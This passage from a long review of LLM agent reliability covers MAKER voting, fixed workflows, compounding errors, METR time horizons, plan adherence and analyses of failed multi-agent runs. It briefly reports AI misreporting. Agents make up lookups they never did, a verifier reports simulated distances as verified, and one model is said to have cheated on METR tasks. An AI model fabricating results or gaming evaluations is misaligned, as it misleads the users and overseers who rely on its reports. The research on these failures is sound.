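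k = ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) / ln((1 − p)/p),

rounded up to a whole number. This grows only with the logarithm of s. At p = 0.99, a task a thousand times longer needs about 1.5 more votes of lead before rounding. The expected cost is approximately

c·s·k / (v(2p − 1)),

where c is the cost of one answer and v is the fraction of answers that the program accepts. Cost therefore grows in proportion to s·ln s. With p = 0.99, a lead of four and every answer accepted, the puzzle takes about 4.1 calls per move, or 4.3 million in total.

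The method depends on having each call cover very few moves. If each call covers m moves, the cost includes an extra factor of 1/p^(m−1), because long answers rarely match exactly. At p = 0.99, that factor is 2.7 for 100 moves per call and about 23,000 for 1,000 moves.

MAKER also discards any answer that is badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens and samples another. Meyerson and colleagues had noticed that when a model's reasoning goes wrong, its answer is often overlong or badly formatted. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with around 0.1% for shorter ones. Long answers were so rare that discarding them hardly changed the average accuracy. Together, the two filters mainly helped by reducing the number of moves on which the first two answers were both wrong.

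Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without extended reasoning, and required a lead of three. All 1,048,575 moves were correct. They had first measured the accuracy and price of several models on a sample of moves, and estimated that stronger reasoning models would cost thousands of dollars more for the same result.

### Why this isn't evidence of planning

Every prompt told the model how to solve the puzzle, and each move had one correct answer that the model could find from two lines of instructions. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this, and say they supplied the method to separate following a strategy from inventing one. By Qi and colleagues' own standard, a model shouldn't do this job, since a short program can list the moves. The experiment is better understood as a test of how reliable a model call can become inside a fixed loop.

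A preliminary experiment went a little further by having models break multiplication problems into smaller ones, vote on how to divide them, and then vote on the answers. With enough voting, the models solved all the test problems with two five-digit numbers and reached the target of 95% with six-digit ones. These problems also have exact answers, which makes votes easy to count. In the invoice repair, two correct patches might not share a single line, so a vote that requires exact matches could go on indefinitely. Meyerson and colleagues suggest having a model judge whether two answers are equivalent, but that judgement could also be wrong.

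Voting also fails when the samples share an error. MAKER came closest to failing this way at move 10,241, which took 18 votes. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and in several answers the model mistook the first disk on one list for the top disk. Two of the sampled wrong answers proposed the same illegal move but gave different resulting positions. MAKER counts a move and its resulting position together, so their votes were split.

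If the wrong answers had agreed, and the chance of a right answer at that move had been only 0.4, requiring a lead of three votes would have produced the right decision 23% of the time. Requiring a lead of ten would have lowered that to 1.7%. More votes make the most common answer more certain to win, whether or not it is correct. If the invoice company's bug report wrongly implies that listed prices include tax, every call may vote for the same bad patch. Meyerson and colleagues propose rewording the prompt between samples or using a mixture of models, which might help with misreadings like the one at move 10,241 but would not correct a false statement in the bug report.

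### Turning repeated runs into fixed workflows

MAKER needs someone to supply the steps. *Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) describes a way to get those steps from agents. Malik works at Microsoft Azure Networking, and the system the paper describes handles tens of thousands of incidents a month on a large cloud network.

An unfamiliar incident goes to an agent, which can investigate freely but needs a person's approval before it changes anything. If the agent resolves the incident, software converts the record of the run into a template. The software extracts the tool calls in order, identifies the conditions on which the agent branched, replaces details such as device names with parameters, and marks the points where a person must approve an action.

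After at least ten successful runs with no safety violations, the template moves to a hybrid form, in which code fixes the steps and the model only interprets or classifies what it finds. To qualify, at least 90% of runs must have taken the same sequence of actions, the template must pass automatically generated tests, and no person may have overridden it recently. Ordinary rules can replace the model completely after at least fifty successful hybrid runs in which the model's classifications were at least 99% consistent. The rules must first cover all the variation seen so far, the workflow must pass its tests without the model, and a person must review the logic.

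A workflow can also move back to an earlier form. In one case, a program failed because a firmware update had changed the format of the command output it read. The system returned the workflow to its hybrid form, in which the model could read the new format, and promoted it again after a series of clean runs.

Over eight months, the share of runs that used no model rose from zero to about 45%. Another 30% were hybrid, and agents still controlled the other 25%. Malik reports that the agent cost per incident fell by more than 70% while incidents roughly doubled. The token counts alone make that drop in cost plausible. An agent run uses 10,000 to 50,000 tokens and a hybrid run uses 1,000 to 5,000, so at either end of those ranges the new mix would use 72% fewer tokens per run than agents handling every run.

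The evidence on quality is much weaker. Malik says the system resolves over 90% of common types of incident without help and fewer than 5% of its repairs are unnecessary, but gives no comparable figures from the start of the period. The data come from one organisation, with no control group that kept using agents for everything. The workflows that became fixed were the ones agents already handled nearly the same way every time, so they probably covered the easiest incidents.

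The promotion thresholds are also fairly low. A workflow that fails one time in five has an 11% chance of succeeding ten times in a row, and one that fails one time in twenty has an 8% chance of succeeding fifty times in a row. Malik acknowledges that a workflow can be promoted too early and relies on demotion and human review to limit the damage.

Malik also argues that each promotion preserves or improves safety, because fixed code is easier to audit and reproduce than an agent's run. Malik is right about auditing, but a reproducible workflow also repeats a wrong action on every incident that triggers it, whereas an agent that varies its approach might get some of those incidents right.

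### Cases nobody foresaw

The main objection to fixed steps is that designers can't anticipate everything. For example, the extra tax on the invoices might be correct because the law changed last month and the tests are out of date. A script that asks the model for a test exposing the bug, and then for a patch, would get both, and the patch would make a correct program incorrect with all its tests passing. An agent that could choose its next step might look up the tax rules first.

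Defenders of fixed control reply that the script should have an explicit path for exceptions. The first stage could let the model answer "this may not be a bug", and the code would then send the case to someone who knows the tax rules. Anthropic recommends defining fallback behaviour and retry logic for every step. In Qi and colleagues' design, the program can retry a failed model call, send it to a stronger model, or record that part of the work as unfinished. Writing these paths takes effort, and a designer who didn't anticipate a change in the law may not think to include the "not a bug" answer either.

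A broader remedy is to escalate whatever the code doesn't recognise. Malik's system sends new incidents and broken workflows back to an agent, so designers don't need to predict each failure, but the code must still detect it. The firmware update was easy to detect because the program failed visibly. If the update had kept the format but changed a measurement from megabits to megabytes, the workflow could have continued with numbers one-eighth of their correct size.

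The most flexible reply is to put a bounded agent inside a stage. In the invoice example, code would still specify the four stages and the final test run, but an agent would choose its own searches to investigate the cause, up to a limit of perhaps thirty actions. If it found the change in the law, it could report that instead of proposing a patch. This answers most of the objection, but it gives up much of the case for fixing the sequence in code, because the model would again choose every step of the investigation, which is the longest and least predictable part of the repair.

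## Whether errors multiply with task length

An agent that chooses its own thirty actions within a stage succeeds 74% of the time if each action is right 99% of the time and any mistake ruins the investigation. Advocates of planning and of fixed code both rely on calculations like this one. Whether these calculations apply to real agents depends on how errors combine.

### The formula

Suppose a task has n steps, the agent gets each one right with probability p, the steps are independent, and no mistake can be undone. The chance of success is then p multiplied by itself n times, or p^n. To find the longest task that the agent completes with probability s, set p^H = s and take logarithms:

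H = ln(s) / ln(p).

If an agent completes each step with probability p = 0.99, independently of the other steps, it completes 36.6% of 100-step tasks, and its success rate falls to 50% at about 69 steps. At p = 0.999, this 50% horizon is about 693 steps. When p is close to 1, the 50% horizon is roughly 0.693/(1 − p), so halving the per-step error rate roughly doubles the horizon.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this relation to argue that short tests understate progress. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks negligible on a single-step test, but it makes the horizon ten times longer. But by the same arithmetic, an agent could make only about one error in 6,000 actions if it had to complete the sixty-action invoice repair 99% of the time.

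The assumption that no mistake can be undone is false for many tasks, since even the successful runs in AgentProcessBench contained incorrect steps. The formula holds only if p is the chance that a step does no lasting damage, which is harder to measure than the chance that it is correct.

### Subtasks, checks and retries

Dividing a task into parts does not by itself change its success rate. If a task has a hundred steps, each with success probability p = 0.99, then a subtask of ten steps succeeds with probability q = 0.99^10, or 90.4%. All ten subtasks succeed with probability q^10, or 36.6%, the same as for the undivided task.

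The benefit comes from checking each part before starting the next. Suppose the harness tests the result of every subtask, undoes a rejected one and lets the agent try it once more, keeping the second result without a further check. If the check catches a fraction d of failures and wrongly rejects a fraction f of correct results, the success rate of one subtask becomes

r = q + q(1 − q)(d − f).

If the check rejects a result, the agent tries the step once more and succeeds with probability q. The second attempt can fix a failure, but it can also replace a correct result with a wrong one. The check therefore helps only if it rejects a larger share of failures than of correct results. The table gives the results for the 100-step task.

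| Check after each subtask | One subtask succeeds | All ten succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 36.6% |
| Catches half of failures | 94.8% | 58.4% |
| Catches half of failures, rejects a tenth of correct work | 93.9% | 53.3% |
| Catches all failures | 99.1% | 91.2% |
| Catches all failures, rejects a tenth of correct work | 98.2% | 83.6% |
| Catches all failures, but the agent cannot undo a fifth of them | 97.4% | 76.5% |

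With the perfect check, retries add about ten steps on average. Checking only at the end, and repeating the whole task once if it fails, would add about 63 steps on average and raise success to only 60%. MAKER applies the same idea as often as possible, using voting to check every move.

Irreversible actions reduce the value of d. If the agent has emailed a wrong invoice to a customer, even a perfect check can only reveal the error. False alarms are also worse when an action is irreversible. If a check misses a completed refund, the agent will pay it again, turning a correct result into an error.

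The table also assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. Retries, like MAKER's voting, help little when every attempt rests on the same misunderstanding.

### When a model's own mistakes cause more

Sinha and colleagues tested whether models make errors at a constant rate, using a task that requires no planning. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of a hundred common five-letter words. On each turn, the experimenters supply one word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. The experimenters therefore provide both the plan, which is the sequence of words, and all the knowledge the model needs, which is in the dictionary.

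They first tested open models without letting them reason before answering, using four sizes of Qwen3 (4 to 32 billion parameters) and three of Gemma3 (4 to 27 billion). All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, its chance would not have fallen to 50% until turn 69. The models could look up numbers and add them almost perfectly as separate tasks, so most of the difficulty came from doing both while keeping a running total.

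Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. Sinha and colleagues count a turn as correct if the model adds the right number to whatever total it last reported, so an earlier mistake does not by itself make later turns wrong. To explain the decline, they considered whether the growing context might be harder to use or the model's earlier errors might make new ones more likely.

To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, controlled what share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, the smaller models were still less accurate than at the start, so length alone reduced their accuracy. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) remained nearly perfect. But as the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy fell in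 the large models too. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to predict how a text is likely to continue tends to follow a record of mistakes with another mistake.

Reasoning removed self-conditioning in the Qwen3 models. With thinking enabled, their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reward training may have made these models less likely to continue a pattern and more likely to answer correctly. Another possible explanation is that the harness deletes the reasoning from previous turns, so the model reasons through each turn without it. Gemma3 models that had only been prompted to reason step by step still showed self-conditioning.

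Telling models to recheck their earlier totals was less successful. It helped Gemma3 at first, but the extra text filled its context sooner, and the Qwen3 thinking models sometimes made new mistakes while checking. Keeping only the most recent turns in the context worked well. This suits a running total, which contains everything the next turn needs, but in the invoice repair, dropping older turns could remove the one observation that explains the bug.

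Reasoning also let models do far more steps in one turn. When given many words at once, DeepSeek-V3 could handle no more than six without reasoning, while DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart, handled over 100. At 80% accuracy, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. *Think Fast* (2026) finds a similar dependence on reasoning in a newer model. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 has a 50% time horizon of about three minutes, although the interval runs from 0.8 to 62 minutes.

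It is less clear how often self-conditioning ruins real tasks. Sinha and colleagues searched other researchers' notes on failed runs for agents that repeated earlier mistakes until the run failed. They estimate that about 48% of failures on ALFWorld, 33% on WebShop and 20% on GAIA, a test of general assistants, fit this pattern. But an agent might repeat a bad search because it can't generate a better one, in which case the first mistake didn't cause the second.

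### Evidence from 2026

No one appears to have published a repeat of the altered-history experiment on a 2026 frontier model. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports a fairly similar experiment. Placing wrong answers in the context lowered models' performance by 10% to 62%, averaged across domains, and more wrong answers did more harm. In a multiple-choice test, the experimenters picked the wrong answers at random, so the models weren't simply repeating mistakes they would have made anyway. However, these were wrong answers to the current question, whereas Sinha and colleagues studied mistakes on earlier steps.

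Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, tracked each kind of error separately in a 400-step bookkeeping task. At each step, Qwen3-8B received a record with a code and two numbers. Without reasoning, it had to count the records so far, add the two numbers and say whether the code had appeared before. In twenty runs, it never miscounted, and its errors in processing the current record stayed fairly steady. But its chance of a first error in recognising duplicates rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second.

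That rise doesn't require self-conditioning, because the later steps were harder. They included duplicates from 150 or 300 steps earlier, which the model often missed, and there were more old codes to confuse with new ones. For duplicates from 5 or 40 steps earlier, it missed no more in the second half than in the first. A single value of p would have hidden this increase in difficulty.

Serval also changed one of the model's counts to make it ten too high. In all twenty runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. This differs from self-conditioning, because adding one to a wrong count is a correct update. When the experimenter supplied the true count before each later message, every run returned to the correct count within two steps. A harness that keeps the count in code would provide the same protection.

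Adding context meant to help the model sometimes made it less accurate. A list of the codes already seen reduced errors in recognising duplicates but led to miscounts in all twenty runs. Irrelevant text also caused miscounts in every run. These results come from one small model run without reasoning, so they justify little more than testing such reminders before using them.

Frontier models still do worse on longer sequences. *ExeWorldBench* (2026), which tests models on writing code for working 3D scenes, reports that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 (run in Claude Code) scored about a fifth as much on 13-stage scenes as on short ones. GPT-6 Astra's score fell much less when it ran in OpenAI's Codex harness, so the harness affects the decline. It is unclear from the scores whether later stages failed because of earlier ones or because long scenes are harder to build.

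### Ord's half-life

The formula can also use time instead of steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task. This chance, given that the agent hasn't yet failed, is called a hazard rate. If T50 is the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, its success rate on a task of length t is

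S(t) = 2^(−t/T50).

Doubling the length of a task therefore squares the chance of success. The length at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time is T80 = T50 × ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.322 × T50. For 99% success, the multiplier is about 1/70.

Ord based the hypothesis on METR's first set of 170 tasks, mostly in software. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes on these tasks, a ratio of 0.25, which he considered close enough to the predicted 0.322 given the noise. He also noticed that people did better on long tasks than the hypothesis predicts, succeeding about half the time at 1.5 hours and more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. Ord gives the prediction for 12 hours as 6.25%, but his squaring rule makes it 0.4%, so the discrepancy is larger than he says.

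The ratio has been lower for several later models. METR estimated both horizons for Claude Opus 4.5 on its original suite and for Claude Mythos Preview on the newer suite. The GPT-5 figures are METR's, as reported by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | – | – | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
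| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 3 h 06 min | at most 0.19 |

If the hazard were constant, Opus 4.5's 80% horizon would be about 93 minutes, more than three times METR's estimate. The figures for Mythos are less certain, because METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR (2026) also found that its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's cheating.

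These ratios come from a fitted curve, not from independent measurements at two lengths. METR assumes that the logarithm of the odds of success falls by a constant amount each time task length doubles. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) reports that this amount averages about 0.6 on METR's original tasks. At that slope, raising the success rate from 50% (even odds) to 80% (four to one) requires halving the task length ln(4)/0.6 = 2.3 times, which gives a ratio of 0.20. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), likewise reports 80% horizons roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons. Low ratios are therefore normal, although Opus 4.5 is an outlier.

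In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord largely withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis. Another researcher had fitted the data with a Weibull curve, S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k), where λ sets the timescale. The hazard is constant if k = 1 and falls with time if k is below 1. Every model's k was below 1, typically around 0.6, and the human value was 0.37. With k = 0.6, the 80% horizon is 0.15 times the 50% horizon. Ord had expected Opus 4.5's k to be closer to the human value because its ratio between these horizons was unusual. It wasn't, and he remains puzzled.

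The choice of curve matters most when estimating horizons at high success rates. For an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours, a constant hazard gives a 99% horizon of 104 seconds, and the Weibull curve with k = 0.6 gives six seconds. METR's own curve fits slightly better than the Weibull curve and, according to Ord, implies a 99% horizon twenty times longer. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

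### A mixture of easy and hard tasks

A falling hazard in METR's horizon estimates doesn't establish that agents become more reliable as they work, because the estimates use whether each run succeeded, not when it went wrong. They compare short tasks with long ones, and Ord pointed out in 2025 that a mixture of task difficulties could make the hazard appear to fall even if it were constant within every task.

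Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy, with a half-life of eight hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. The average success rate is

S(t) = ½ · 2^(−t/480) + ½ · 2^(−t/30),

with t in minutes. This reaches 80% at 20 minutes and 50% at about 91 minutes, a ratio of 0.22. The hard tasks bring the average below 80% early, while the easy ones keep it near 50% for much longer. On the longest tasks, nearly all the successes are on easy ones, which makes the agent look as if it had become more dependable. Errors in the estimated task lengths would also flatten the curve and lower the ratio. METR's newer suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of them.

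GPT-5's success rate varies widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If GPT-5 had an independent 50% chance of success on every run, all six results would agree on only about 3% of tasks, instead of two thirds. Much of the failure at this length therefore depends on which task the agent gets. Retrying would help little on the third that it always fails.

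This may be even more true of open-ended work. METR's November 2026 update added longer tasks and some that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful. Such a complete failure looks more like a missing ability than an accumulation of small errors.

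### Sudden collapse

Some agents work competently for a long time and then stop making sense. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had agents run a simulated vending-machine business, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. No single decision was difficult, but a run could use more than 20 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs. Every model also had runs that failed badly, for example because the model misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order. Some agents then got stuck in long, irrelevant loops and rarely recovered.

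A sudden collapse is compatible with a constant hazard. A radioactive atom also decays all at once, and the smooth curve appears only in the average over many atoms. *Vending-Bench* also provides evidence about what happens after an error. A slip such as expecting stock a day early led to a series of further mistakes, as self-conditioning would predict. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between the collapses and the point at which the context window filled up, so running out of memory probably wasn't the cause. The models are old, and how often they collapsed is little evidence of how often current models would.

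### Separating the three kinds of error

An agent's errors can be independent, caused by earlier errors, or caused by the particular task. All three kinds lower success on long tasks, so plotting success against length won't distinguish them. Chen and colleagues' survey lists a general theory of long-horizon reliability among the field's open problems.

An experiment could separate them by combining METR's repeated runs with Sinha and colleagues' altered histories. Researchers would run an agent twenty times on each of many tasks and record every error. They would also save the environment's state partway through successful runs and restart the agent from there with one of three histories: one with no mistakes, one with a mistake the agent had already repaired, and one with neutral text of the same length in place of that mistake. The files, database and remaining work would be identical,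 so any difference in later errors would have to come from the history.

| Kind of error | Across repeated runs of one task | After a repaired mistake | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Errors occur at different steps | No change in error rate | Checks and retries |
| Self-reinforcing | Errors cluster after the first one | Error rate rises | A cleaner context |
| Task-specific | Errors recur at the same step | No change in error rate | Another method, more training or a person |

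For the invoice repair, the researchers might restart two copies of the agent at action 30, with the discount routine in its original state. One copy's history would show that it had edited the wrong file and reverted the change, while the other's would contain neutral text instead. If the first copy made more mistakes, the harness should probably remove failed attempts from the context once the agent has undone them. If both copies misread the same line of the tax code, a cleaner context wouldn't help.

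The experiment would need about 2,300 steps with each history to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 1% to 2% per step, at the usual 5% significance level. It would need more if errors within a run are correlated.

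## Whether agents follow their plans, and where long runs go wrong

A plan can raise an agent's score even if the agent ignores half of it. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, therefore compared what agents planned with what they did. Agents that wrote a plan used one of four planning modes:

- Predefined: write a complete plan and never change it.
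- Sequential: carry out one step at a time and revise the remaining steps when necessary.
- Hierarchical: divide the task into subgoals and have an orchestrator hand them to workers.
- Search: write up to four alternative plans, try each from a fresh start, and let a model acting as judge pick the best run.

The experiment had three conditions. In the first, the agent ran in a ReAct loop without an explicit plan. In the second, it picked a mode and wrote a plan, which the same loop received as text in its context. In the third, it again picked a mode, and a program passed the task to an executor built for that mode, so the mode determined the control flow. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B ran three times on ALFWorld, WebArena, SWE-bench Verified and Mind2Web, a test of multi-step tasks on websites.

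### How often agents keep to the order of their plans

For the agents whose plan existed only as text, a rule-based program matched each planned step to the actions taken. A run counted as preserving its plan if the agent carried out every matchable step in the written order, with any number of extra actions in between. The table gives the percentage of runs that preserved their plan, as a range across the three models.

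| Benchmark | All plans | Under 4 steps | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 22–27 | 53–92 | 37–50 | 5–21 | 0–1 |
| Mind2Web | 28–45 | 62–73 | 25–39 | 13–31 | 9–13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 12–25 | 33–48 | 13–26 | 4–16 | 6–21 |
| WebArena | 42–68 | 66–85 | 59–69 | 40–64 | 18–52 |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 22–45% for "three benchmarks", evidently the first three in the table. The lower end should be 12%, Gemma's result on SWE-bench. The range also excludes WebArena, where agents kept to their plans more often. Oota and colleagues attribute the WebArena result to short plans averaging 3.3 to 3.8 steps, but the plans in their own results average 5.1 to 6.7 steps, no shorter than those on Mind2Web or SWE-bench.

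Some of the decline with length follows from the scoring, since a longer plan has more steps to miss. On Mind2Web, Gemma preserved 24.8% of plans with four or five steps. If its chance of carrying out each step were independent and stayed the same, it would preserve about 13% of plans with six or seven steps, which is close to the actual 13.4%. On ALFWorld, the same calculation gives a fall from 49.6% to 36%, but the actual fall was to 4.8%, so the extra steps explain only part of that decline.

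Hierarchical plans had low scores, and Oota and colleagues conclude that an ordinary loop is particularly bad at following them. But these plans were also longer, and length alone could explain Qwen's result on Mind2Web. Its hierarchical plans there averaged 6.6 steps, and it preserved 17.3% of them, compared with 17.9% of all its plans with six or seven steps.

The measure is rough. Two people who judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs agreed on only 71%, with a kappa of 0.35 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The program's kappa was 0.31 with one person and 0.34 with the other, so it agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other.

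### What a matching executor adds

The table shows DeepSeek's success rates as percentages.

| Benchmark | No plan | Plan as text | Matching executor, model picks the mode | Matching executor, best single mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 44.0 | 48.0 | 72.1 | 91.8 (search) |
| Mind2Web | 5.8 | 3.8 | 5.1 | 5.7 (search) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 38.4 | 36.0 | 41.5 | 44.2 (hierarchical) |
| WebArena | 45.5 | 47.2 | 46.0 | 58.0 (search) |

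The paper's headline gains are about 44 percentage points on ALFWorld and 8 on SWE-bench. Both compare a plan given as text with the single mode that did best on the test tasks, and both are for DeepSeek only. When DeepSeek picked its own mode, the gains were about half as large on ALFWorld and two thirds as large on SWE-bench, and there was no gain on WebArena.

Search also gets several attempts at each task, 3.35 on average. To measure how much that helps, Oota and colleagues ran the plain ReAct agent three times per task and had the same judge pick a run. DeepSeek's success on ALFWorld rose from 44.0% to 52.6%, still far below search's 91.8%. For Qwen, the extra attempts accounted for about half of search's lead on ALFWorld. On SWE-bench, three plain runs and a judge did slightly better than search with both models, reaching 41.0% with DeepSeek. That is about three points below the hierarchical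 executor, which makes more model calls than a plain agent.

It isn't clear that these gains come from following the plan. The predefined executor never changes its plan, so it should do well if they do. With DeepSeek, it beat the plan given as text by 7.6 points on ALFWorld and 1.2 on SWE-bench, but scored 10 points lower on WebArena. On ALFWorld, Gemma rose from 15.3% in the ordinary loop to 51.5% with a fixed plan. Strict execution may therefore be most useful to a model that can't manage an open-ended loop.

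Oota and colleagues give completion figures for only one SWE-bench run. In that run, DeepSeek's hierarchical plans contained 13.7 units of work on average, and the executor completed 2.0 of them. It finished the whole plan on 0.5% of tasks. This mode was still DeepSeek's most successful on the benchmark, so nearly all of its correct patches came from unfinished plans.

Plan quality was also a poor predictor of success. Another model rated ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3 without seeing the runs, and the correlation between rating and success never exceeded 0.18. Most modes averaged above 2.5, so the ratings may have varied too little to reveal much. Still, a reviewer who approved plans because they looked sensible would have approved most of the plans that failed.

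### Choosing a planning mode

The models were poor at choosing a mode, scoring lower with their own choices than with the best single mode in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. Oota and colleagues say this happened in all 12, but Gemma scored 43.2% on WebArena with its own choices and 37.8% with the best single mode.

They also shuffled each model's choices among the tasks, keeping the number of times it chose each mode the same. The real choices did not do significantly better than the shuffled ones in any of the ten combinations tested, which did not include Gemma on WebArena. So the models chose some modes more often than others but showed no sign of fitting the mode to the task. Eight worked examples raised DeepSeek's ALFWorld score from 65.6% to 81.2% when it reasoned before choosing, though examples helped much less elsewhere. Reasoning without examples did not reliably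 help, and it lowered DeepSeek's WebArena score from 46.0% to 38.4%.

Choosing modes better might add little anyway. DeepSeek would score 95.3% on ALFWorld if a successful mode were picked for each task in hindsight, while running search three times solved 97.8% of tasks at least once. On every benchmark, three tries with the best mode exceeded perfect choice or came within three percentage points of it. Both figures assume that something can recognise the successful attempt. If nothing can, choosing the right mode the first time is more valuable.

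### When leaving a plan is a fault

One ALFWorld plan listed two routes for heating a tomato and throwing it away, one starting at the fridge and the other at the countertop. The agent opened the fridge, then went to the countertop and took the tomato from there. It had no reason to complete every step of both routes, so Oota and colleagues warn against comparing search plans, such as this one, with ordered plans.

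The same can happen with an ordered plan. In the invoice repair, writing the failing test might reveal the faulty line, so the agent can skip "locate the line responsible", but it should still do the final test run. Leaving a plan is a fault when the agent omits a necessary step and nothing else serves that step's purpose. Sutton and colleagues' result on interrupting options supports this view, since an agent that could never abandon an option would miss better choices.

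Order-preservation scores don't distinguish these cases. A designer can mark the few steps that must happen, enforce them in code and treat the rest of the plan as advice. The harness can also require the agent to record any change of plan before acting on it, so that a reviewer can tell a revision from an oversight.

### Where 95 failed runs went wrong

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which 95 failed runs first went wrong. Of these, 88 came from Who&When, a public collection of multi-agent failures on questions that require research. Who&When supplied 29 runs from Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs a fixed team that includes a web browser agent and a coder, and 59 from CaptainAgent, in which a manager assembles a team of experts for each question. The remaining seven runs came from a mixed collection.

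Claude, Anthropic's language model, annotated the runs, with a separate instance reading each one in full. Each instance recorded the earliest fault that contributed to the final failure, any evidence against it, and any response. In the Who&When runs, the median position of this fault was 18% of the way through the run. The typical gap between the fault and the visible failure was 67% of the run.

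In 42% of the faults, an agent had adequate information but made the wrong decision. In another 26%, an agent made something up, such as a lookup it had never performed. In 11%, an agent misread or ignored an observation.

Human annotators had already marked a "decisive" step in each Who&When run, the one whose correction would have prevented the failure. Claude chose the same step in 45% of runs and was within one step of it in 59%. It chose an earlier step in 37 runs and a later one in 11. Some disagreement is expected because Claude was asked for the earliest fault, which may be a wrong assumption in the plan, and the decisive step may be the action based on it. Asking for the earliest fault also moves the median fault position towards the start of the run. Wang, Wen and colleagues don't report how well people agree when using their categories, so the shares of decisions and inventions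 are less certain than the positions.

Many of the runs were also short. The CaptainAgent runs had a median of nine steps, so 18% of the way through a run of that length is only the second step. The Magentic-One runs had a median of 33 steps, which is closer to a long task, but agreement within one step fell to 45% on those runs.

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the record contained evidence that contradicted the error before the run failed. In 60 of those 68 (88%), no agent acted on it. In 41 of the 60, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In the other 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. For example, one verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

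Every run in the sample failed, so the sample could not include runs in which an agent noticed the contradiction and recovered. The 88% figure therefore doesn't show how often agents ignore evidence against their mistakes in general. The same selection affects the finding that, in the 29 runs where a problem was flagged, no response fully removed the error. A typical response changed the next action but kept the underlying false belief, so the agent soon got stuck again.

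A raw-log search that did not depend on Claude also found a fault outside the agents. In 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs in the full collection, the model provider's content filter stopped the orchestrator. In 25 of these, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. In 21 of those 25 runs, human labelers blamed an agent other than the orchestrator.

### Planning and memory failures on longer tasks

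The 95 runs weren't versions of the same tasks at different lengths, so they can't show how failures change as tasks get longer. Wang, Bai and colleagues controlled task length directly in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026). They define a task's length as the fewest actions an ideal agent would need, which is eight for finding and buying wireless headphones under $200. By this definition, buying the headphones is still a short task even if an agent fails repeatedly and takes fifty actions.

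In one study, researchers lengthened tasks by inserting necessary steps, such as permission checks, or by joining several tasks into one. They collected more than 3,100 runs of GPT-5 variants and Claude-4 models on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. A language-model judge then assigned the failures to seven categories, and a failure could belong to more than one.

| Category | What goes wrong |
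|---|---|
| Environment | The agent misses a change or an error, such as a refused command |
| Instruction | The request is unclear, or the agent understands only part of it |
| False assumption | The agent acts on an unchecked belief, such as that every table has a creation date |
| Planning error | The agent chooses the wrong steps or the wrong order |
| History error accumulation | Earlier mistakes affect later steps |
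| Memory limitation | The agent's memory or context can't supply what a step needs |
| Catastrophic forgetting | The agent loses a constraint it was following |

As tasks became longer, planning errors and memory failures became the main causes of failure. Wang, Bai and colleagues conclude that larger base models won't be enough and that agents need better methods for planning, memory and control during a run. The change in the mix of failures doesn't establish this, because inserting steps and conditions gives an agent more to plan and remember, which would probably make those failures more common with any model. Testing the conclusion would require comparing models of different sizes at the same task lengths.

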